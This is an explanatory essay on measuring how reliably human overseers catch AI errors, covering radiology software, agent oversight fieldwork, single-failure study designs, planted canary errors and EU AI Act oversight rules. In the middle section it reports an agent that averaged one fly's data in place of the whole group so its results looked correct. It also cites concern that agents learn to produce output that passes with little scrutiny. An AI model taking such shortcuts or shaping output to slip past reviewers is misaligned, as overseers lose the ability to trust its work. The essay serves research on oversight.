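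These two pairs of figures give a d′ of about 0.5 both with and without the software, so the radiologists were no better with it at telling cancers from harmless spots. The marks made them more suspicious, and because a quarter of the women in the set had cancer, this produced many more correct answers.

By 2008, US radiologists were using computer-aided detection software for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 mammograms from ordinary practice, read by 271 radiologists. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience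 can't explain the lack of benefit.

The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. The software also wasn't assigned at random, and clinics that bought it may have differed in other ways. Still, a benefit as large as the one in the laboratory should have been visible in so many mammograms.

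The most likely explanation is that the marks so rarely point to a cancer in practice. Even on the most optimistic estimate of the software's performance, Lehman and colleagues calculate that radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer they found. In the laboratory study, radiologists considered about 110 marks for each extra correct reading. People who learn that marks are almost always wrong may stop taking them seriously, and may also look less carefully at areas without one.

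With computer-aided detection, even relative validity failed, because the ranking that justified buying the software disappeared in practice. A similar failure could easily happen with AI oversight. A tool that highlights suspicious lines in an agent's code might help participants in a study where half the tasks contain an error, but become a nuisance in a workplace where one task in a hundred does.

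### How scientists oversee agents

In experiments on oversight, participants are usually shown an output and judge it. Passi and Singh describe a different practice in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose members test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do routine research tasks. The team decides in advance how to set up each task, lets the agent run without watching it continuously, and then examines the output and the records of what the agent did.

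One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Its final numbers were within the permitted margin, and the scientists first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed the records, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent all of them, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

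An experiment that scored participants by whether the final answer was right would have counted approval of this output as correct. For a scientist, the shortcut is a serious error because it would give a wrong answer with a less typical fly. Detection rates therefore depend on what researchers count as a fault, and a laboratory task with a simple answer key can leave out the faults that matter most to professionals.

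The lead researcher also had quick ways to check an analysis without reading all of it. In a task about walking, one was to plot the positions of a fly's left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something has already gone wrong. Someone who didn't know this might learn nothing from the plot. Even an expert using this check can miss small errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up can shift every label by one video frame, which leaves the plot looking plausible.

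Much of the oversight happens before the agent starts. The team argued about how much of the method to put into the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions could prevent mistakes, but they would also supply some of the reasoning the test was meant to examine. Most users face a similar choice, because explaining every step removes much of the benefit of delegating.

Reading the complete record is seldom practical. In an example that Passi and Singh cite, the five agents in a system exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Passi and Singh conclude that a pause button or an approval prompt is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done.

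These scientists are not typical overseers, because the purpose of their project was to find the agents' mistakes and they had time to do it. A biologist who only wanted the result might have accepted the fly data. Fieldwork like this also can't produce a detection rate, since nobody knows how many errors the team overlooked. But it can help identify what an experiment would have to include, such as access to the agent's records and a chance to set the task.

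### In which direction do laboratories err?

Laboratory studies most likely overstate how ready overseers are to catch rare, unannounced errors, and the overstatement can be large. The radiologists' detection rate fell from 88% in the laboratory to 70% in the clinic. For obviously dangerous commands, the detection rate was 88% in a game full of threats and 14% in sessions with only one. The second comparison exaggerates the effect of expectation, because the people and the commands differed and Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake. But even a smaller effect would be enough to turn a reassuring result into a worrying one.

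Experiments that leave out what overseers know at work probably err in the other direction, underestimating how often a well-informed professional would correct the AI. The child-welfare hotline staff had the call and the family's records, and a developer knows what they asked the agent to do. Participants without such information have little besides the AI's output to go on. Knowing more helps most when people have to reach their own judgement anyway, as the hotline staff did, and helps little when someone has approved so many prompts that they no longer read them.

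The direction of a study's bias therefore depends on what the study adds to the job and what it removes. The typical experiment on AI advice adds many AI errors and removes outside information, and the resulting biases may partly cancel out. No study of AI agents has yet tested the same overseers on the same errors both in a laboratory and in their own work, as the mammography researchers did, so the size of the remaining bias is unknown.

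## Which study designs would avoid overstating how ready overseers are?

The safest design gives each participant one unannounced error after a long run of sound outputs, in work that they do for a living and care about. Such a study needs more participants than the usual one-hour laboratory study and takes longer. Few research teams could make every improvement at once, but they can choose the ones that matter most for the claim they want to make. Employers can also plant errors in live work, although frequent planting changes the behaviour they want to measure.

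### A remedy for each defect

Researchers should use a single-failure design to address expected failures, counting only the first error each person meets towards the main result. They can record a response that the job already calls for, such as approving or refusing an action, instead of asking "Is this correct?" after each output. They should also vary when the error comes and use several different errors across participants, because some errors are much easier to spot than others, as the billing and scheduling tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* showed.

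This design requires many participants. To collect more data from each person, researchers can show further errors after the first and report those results separately. The difference in results between the first error and the later ones gives a rough idea of how much expectation and practice matter in that task.

A study with a realistic error rate can take a long time. If one output in 100 is faulty and each takes a minute to review, a participant will see about one faulty output every 100 minutes. If each takes ten minutes, that interval grows to almost 17 hours. Researchers can therefore use realistic error rates more easily for permission prompts than for long reports or large pieces of code.

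Repeated sessions would address the problem of compressed exposure. In the most informative version, researchers randomly assign some people to encounter their first AI error on the first day and others after several weeks. The driving experiment by Nkusi and colleagues lacked such a first-day group. Adding one doubles the number of participants. Some people will also drop out over the weeks, and those who stay may be more conscientious. An update to the AI partway through would muddle the results, but if researchers keep the same version throughout, they may describe a product that nobody uses any more.

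To give participants something to lose, researchers could have them use an AI on their own projects for a few weeks and, with their agreement, insert one reversible error. But the tasks and the difficulty of the errors would vary between participants, so the study would need more people to give a precise answer. Laboratory tasks that build on one another are cheaper and mainly require longer sessions.

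Recruiting people who do the actual job takes money and patience. Researchers can recruit fewer of them by using a convenience sample to choose between interfaces, when the task needs no specialist knowledge, and keeping the professionals for measuring the detection rate. They should draw those professionals at random from the rota if they can, because a manager who picks the volunteers may send the best people.

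Participants should also have the records, software and colleagues they would normally consult, as well as their usual other duties.

### How many people a claim requires

Suppose a company wants to claim that its overseers catch at least 90% of a certain kind of serious error. Researchers test *n* people with one error each, and all of them catch it. If the true detection rate were only 90%, the chance of such a perfect result would be 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no higher than 5%:

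*0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 28.4*

The study therefore needs 29 people. By the same calculation, a claim of at least 50% would need five people, and a claim of at least 99% would need 299.

The number grows quickly once somebody misses the error. Researchers then have to add up the chances of every result at least as good as the one they got.

| People who missed the error | People needed for the 90% claim | Share who caught it |
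|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 100% |
| 1 | 46 | 97.8% |
| 2 | 61 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 76 | 96.1% |
| 5 | 103 | 95.1% |
| 10 | 167 | 94.0% |

Researchers have to choose a row before they start. If they test 29 people, see one miss and then recruit 17 more, they have given themselves two chances to pass. The risk of wrongly supporting the claim rises from about 5% to about 7%, and further if they extend the study again.

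A study of 29 people that allows no misses would also fail most good teams. Overseers who really catch 95% of errors would have only a 23% chance of passing it, compared with 78% for a study of 167 people that allows ten misses. A company that kept repeating the small study would eventually pass by luck.

In most of the experiments on AI oversight, people caught far fewer than 90% of errors, so estimating the detection rate may be more useful than setting a pass mark. If the rate is near 50%, researchers need about 385 people to estimate it to within 5 percentage points.

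If a study gives ten people ten errors each, the 100 observations are correlated, because a careful person tends to catch most of the errors and a careless one to miss most of them. A standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 100 observations are equivalent to only about 36 independent ones. Worse, 90 of the 100 come from people who have already encountered an error.

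### Why waiting for natural errors doesn't work

Suppose one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous and a person reviews 60 actions an hour. A dangerous action then comes up about every 17 hours, or roughly every two working days. Waiting for 29 people to see one each would take about 480 hours of reviewing in total, on average. About one participant in 20 would still not have seen one after 50 hours.

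Researchers also have to know that an error occurred. When an overseer approves a silent failure, no one may ever discover it, so the misses can't be counted. A planted error solves both problems, because the researchers know when it will occur and what a correct response would be.

### Measuring detection at several error rates

Even with planted errors, few studies can afford a rate of one in 1,000. Researchers can instead assign people at random to higher error rates, measure how detection falls as errors become rarer, and extrapolate. In signal detection theory, an ideal overseer's criterion rises in proportion to the logarithm of the odds that an output is sound. If real people's criterion does the same, even if less steeply, then

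*z(detection rate) = a − b × ln[(1 − p) / p]*

*p* is the error rate, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *a* gives detection when half the outputs are faulty, and *b* measures how much detection falls as faults become rarer. Two groups are enough to estimate both *a* and *b*.

In the invented example below, people catch 80% of errors when 50% of the outputs are faulty and 65% when 10% are. The last column shows how the extrapolation would change if the true figure were 60% or 70% instead of 65%.

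| Error rate | Detection rate | How obtained | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | Measured | — |
| 10% | 65% | Measured | 60% to 70% |
| 1% | 46% | Extrapolated | 35% to 57% |
| 0.1% | 28% | Extrapolated | 16% to 44% |

A 5-point uncertainty in the measurement grows to 12 to 16 points at the lowest error rate. Even 5-point precision would take about 350 independent observations at the 10% error rate.

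The extrapolation also rests on assumptions that could easily fail. It assumes that sensitivity stays the same, so people read as carefully when errors are rare and only become more reluctant to object. If they stop reading, detection will fall faster than the formula predicts. It also assumes that errors are equally hard to spot at every rate and that the consequences of missing them stay the same. Participants need time to learn how common errors are, because someone who has seen ten sound outputs can't tell whether one in 20 is faulty or one in 1,000. Caruso and colleagues found that people adjust less without feedback, so participants should get about as much of it as overseers do at work.

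Researchers can partly check the formula by adding a third group at the lowest error rate that is practical to test. In the example, they would predict that people catch 46% of errors when the error rate is 1%, then test that prediction. If the third group caught only 25%, the formula would have failed, and its estimate for 0.1% would probably be too high as well. A correct prediction would make the 0.1% estimate more believable without proving it.

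### Planting errors in live work

Airport security already uses planted errors. In threat image projection, software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Screeners respond as they would to a real threat. The software then identifies the picture as artificial, and it also alerts screeners when they have missed one. This gives supervisors a running detection rate for people doing their normal work.

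Many employers similarly test their staff with simulated phishing, sending harmless imitations of emails that try to steal passwords and recording who clicks on the link and who reports the message. This is in one way closer to overseeing an AI agent, because people read email to get their work done, whereas a screener's whole job is to look for threats. But an employer can reduce the click rate by writing clumsier emails, without making anyone more careful. Likewise, a detection rate for planted AI errors means little unless the errors are about as hard to notice as real ones.

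In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors, called canaries, in the output of AI agents. If an overseer misses one, the employer could offer a break, a different task or retraining. Canaries are appealing partly because they don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues would combine them with other signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. This is a position paper, and they haven't tested whether canaries improve oversight.

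They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Once a measure becomes a target, people may learn to satisfy it without doing the underlying job. An overseer who knows the planted errors are always odd-looking shell commands might scan for those and approve everything else.

A single missed canary, or planted error, is weak evidence that an overseer is exhausted. Suppose alert overseers catch 80% of canaries, exhausted ones catch 40%, and one overseer in ten is exhausted at any time. Then only a quarter of those who miss a canary are exhausted. That may justify a ten-minute break, which disrupts little work, but not a mark on someone's record.

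Choosing how often to plant errors is difficult. For the overseer who reviews 60 actions an hour, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous, one planted error per eight-hour day would triple the number of dangerous actions they see. One every four weeks would add only about 10%, but the employer would need more than two years to collect 29 results from that person. A team of 29 overseers would produce as many in four weeks, so rare planting can measure a team's readiness but not an individual's.

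Frequent planting may still be worthwhile as a safety measure. Planting an error in one output in 20 would raise a natural error rate of 0.1% about fiftyfold. But if this keeps people alert, the detection rate is that of overseers who expect errors every day, and it may drop when the planting stops. An employer could test this by randomly assigning teams to frequent or rare planting, then giving every team the same new error.

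Employers also have to choose which errors to plant. Errors that a researcher invents may be easier to spot than those an AI makes. If overseers see only what gets past an automated check, the planted errors should be ones that the check has missed before. In Anthropic's trial, people also caught such errors less often.

### Safety, consent and debriefing

A planted error must do no damage if the overseer approves it, as in Anthropic's trial. In live work, the software should intercept the planted action after approval and alert the overseer immediately, before anyone builds on it. Someone outside the team should keep a list of everything planted, in case the interception fails. Employers should keep these approvals out of any data they use to train the AI. Mitchell and colleagues worry that careless approvals already teach agents to produce output that people approve with little scrutiny,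 and approvals of planted errors would make this worse.

Planted errors can cause some harm even if the interception works. An overseer who is busy with a planted error may overlook a real one, and a doctor who disputes a fake diagnosis has less time for patients. Planting errors in an emergency department at its busiest hour would be reckless, although the results might be most informative then. Replaying old cases in a separate session would be safer, but people would know they were being tested.

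Asking for consent makes test errors less surprising, but a general agreement can preserve most of the surprise. Staff who agree to occasional tests over the next six months know that errors will come, but not when or of what kind. The longer the period, the less the warning should matter on any given day. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*, people who take part in real-world testing under the EU's AI Act must first give free and informed consent. The Act counts anyone who participates as a subject, which seems to include overseers. Free consent is hard to guarantee when the boss is asking, so employers should let people decline without giving a reason.

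Participants should learn afterwards what error the researchers planted and whether they caught it. Debriefed participants could warn colleagues who haven't yet been tested, so researchers can wait until everyone has finished, provided that nobody is relying on a false result in the meantime. After the debriefing, nobody in the group can supply another first-failure result, so a company that wants to repeat the test will need new staff or a very different error.

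### Joint Activity Testing

Researchers can also vary how well the AI performs instead of how often it fails. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University have used this approach, which they call Joint Activity Testing, since 2020. They report separately how well people do when the AI's performance is strong, mediocre or poor. As they explain in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an average can hide rare but severe failures.

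Their largest study had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten past cases from intensive care. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had gone on to have an emergency and low concern for the rest. Participants worked under four conditions:

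- without AI
- with an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- with both the prediction and the annotations

In every condition, they could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so they had evidence with which to overrule the AI.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A drop of more than 100% is possible because performance was measured by how well people separated emergencies from other cases. If unaided participants rated emergencies 3 points higher on average, a 100% drop would mean participants rated both groups the same, and a 120% drop would mean they were more worried about the non-emergency patients. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference.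 Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

The misleading predictions often concerned cases that people handled easily on their own, so lack of knowledge can't explain much of the decline. Morey and his colleagues also doubt that participants had simply stopped trying. They believe the prediction changed how people thought about the patient.

A single average would have looked reassuring. Suppose the AI improved performance by 60% in the 95% of cases where it was at its best, and reduced it by 110% in the 5% where it was at its worst. The average would still show an improvement of about 51%, even though people would be worse than useless at telling who was in danger in one case out of 20.

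However, Joint Activity Testing doesn't remove the four defects. Participants saw only ten cases, too few to build the trust people develop in a system that has worked for months, and no patient depended on their ratings. Nearly all of them were students, who enrolled through a course-related activity. They also rated their concern rather than deciding whether to call for help. The study is good evidence that misleading predictions do harm, but not good evidence of how often nurses on a ward would miss an emergency. In AI Frontiers, the method's developers claim that testing people and AI together is the only reliable way to predict real-world effects. That claim is too strong for a laboratory method, though testing the AI alone would be worse.

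The developers admit that their method is slow, expensive and requires expertise, and they are writing software and a guide to make it easier. The method could be most useful as a first step. A hospital could use it to find out which kinds of AI failure mislead its staff, then plant one of those failures in a single-failure study to measure how many people catch it unprompted.

### How examiners would assess drivers

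Driving authorities face a similar problem, since they may have to decide whether someone is fit to use an automated car. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) asked eight trainers of Dutch driving examiners to demonstrate good use. The trainers sat in the back of a real car in real traffic jams, at a mock driver's station with a screen in place of the windscreen. A professional driver in the front stood in for the automation. The trainers thought aloud throughout, for 73 minutes on average.

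The participants received 88 takeover requests and took over another 43 times without a request, often because the car was holding up other traffic. This supports de Winter and colleagues' criticism that takeover studies focus on people who wait for a signal. Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that an examiner check whether a candidate looks all around the car, tries to work out why the request came, takes over unprompted when necessary and knows which mode the car is in. A test of AI oversight could likewise score whether people look for the cause of a problem and step in before the agent asks them to.

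The researchers acknowledge that a Dutch driving test, which lasts about 30 minutes, is too short to show whether someone can stay attentive during long automated drives. They suggest leaving that mainly to driver training. Their participants were experts, whose behaviour sets a standard for candidates but doesn't predict what ordinary drivers will do. Takeover requests also came about every seven minutes, which might have kept even an ordinary driver alert.

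### Should the law require tests of oversight?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and public services. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people from a distance, two competent people must normally confirm each identification. Article 14 doesn't itself require anyone to test overseers, and it sets no minimum detection rate.

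Nobody has to comply with it yet. An amending law that the EU adopted in July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, applies the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. For systems on the market before these dates, the rules apply only if the design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

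An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, argued that randomised trials of human oversight should be a mandatory part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. It argued that the Act assumes oversight can work, although people often fail to correct bad advice. It cited an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. According to the article, if a trial showed that overseers couldn't prevent an AI's biases, the system should not go into use in that form.

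Random assignment to overseers with the AI, overseers alone or the AI alone would show whether oversight adds anything, which ordinary tests can't. Even if a provider shows that overseers made good decisions with its AI, they might have done just as well without it, or the AI might have done better without them. But a randomised trial can still have all four defects, so a legal duty to run trials would have to include rules about error rates and warnings, or providers could pass by choosing an easy test.

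Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare empirical testing with a checklist. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that overseers have been trained and told about their tendency to overtrust AI, and that a stop button exists. This is quick and cheap, but a company could tick every box while its overseers approved every output. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs and overrode them correctly.

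Langer and colleagues see serious difficulties with empirical tests too. The tests require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is unclear how often a company should repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Some errors have no agreed definition, since there are several standards of fairness and no system can meet them all at once. Small companies would struggle most. Yet the researchers warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. They suggest combining the two approaches by running an empirical test where the checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

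A trial with one error per person, for example, needs about 200 people in each group to tell reliably whether a new interface raises detection from 80% to 90%. If each of the 400 spends two hours on it and their time costs €60 an hour, participants will cost €48,000. That is a small sum for a company selling AI to hospitals across Europe but a large one for a start-up, and preparing and analysing the trial would add to it. In a narrow medical specialty, finding 400 willing participants may be harder than paying for them.

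Delay may be the more serious objection. If a trial takes six months and the AI changes every two months, the results will always be out of date. Waiting also hurts people if the AI would have helped them. Regulators could limit the delay by requiring a full trial before the first sale and only a small single-failure test after major updates. Planted errors could then provide evidence from real use. The Act already requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale, and the Commission must issue guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission could include detection rates for planted errors in that template.

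A trial by the provider would still not test the employer's choice of overseers or the workload it sets, and an interface that works with 20 cases a day may fail with 200. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for making providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, when its causes also lie in the context of use. They also doubt that this duty is easy to enforce. A minimum detection rate would be easier to enforce, but the regulator would have to decide how high it should be and whether the provider or the employer must achieve it.

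### What a study should report

Readers can judge a claim about readiness only if they know how the researchers reached it. The table lists what a study should report and which claims each item can support.

| Item | What to report | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | The share of faulty outputs in the study, and the share expected in real use | A detection rate at the tested error rate, and at others only with a stated extrapolation |
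| Warnings | Everything participants heard or read about possible errors, including questions after each output | A claim about unprompted detection, if there were no warnings |
| First-failure result | How many people caught the first error they met, separately from later ones | A claim about unexpected errors |
| False rejections | The share of sound outputs that participants refused | A claim that people can tell faulty outputs from sound ones |
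| Session length | Time and number of outputs before the first error, and earlier experience with the same AI | A claim about a similar period of use |
| Stakes | What participants lost by missing an error or refusing sound work, and what other work they had | A claim about people under similar pressures |
| Sample | Participants' jobs and experience, how the researchers found them, and whom they excluded | A detection rate for that profession, or only a ranking of designs |

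Suppose an insurer draws 46 claims handlers at random from its staff and plants one wrong payment for each of them in their third week with a new AI assistant. Nobody has warned them, and one output in 200 is faulty. Of the 46 handlers, 45 catch the planted error. If the insurer had decided in advance to allow one miss, it could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of its handlers would catch an error of that kind under those conditions. It couldn't claim that they catch 90% of all the assistant's errors, since others may be harder to spot. To make the same claim about handlers who have used the assistant for a year, it would have to test them at that point, using handlers who had not been given a planted error before.
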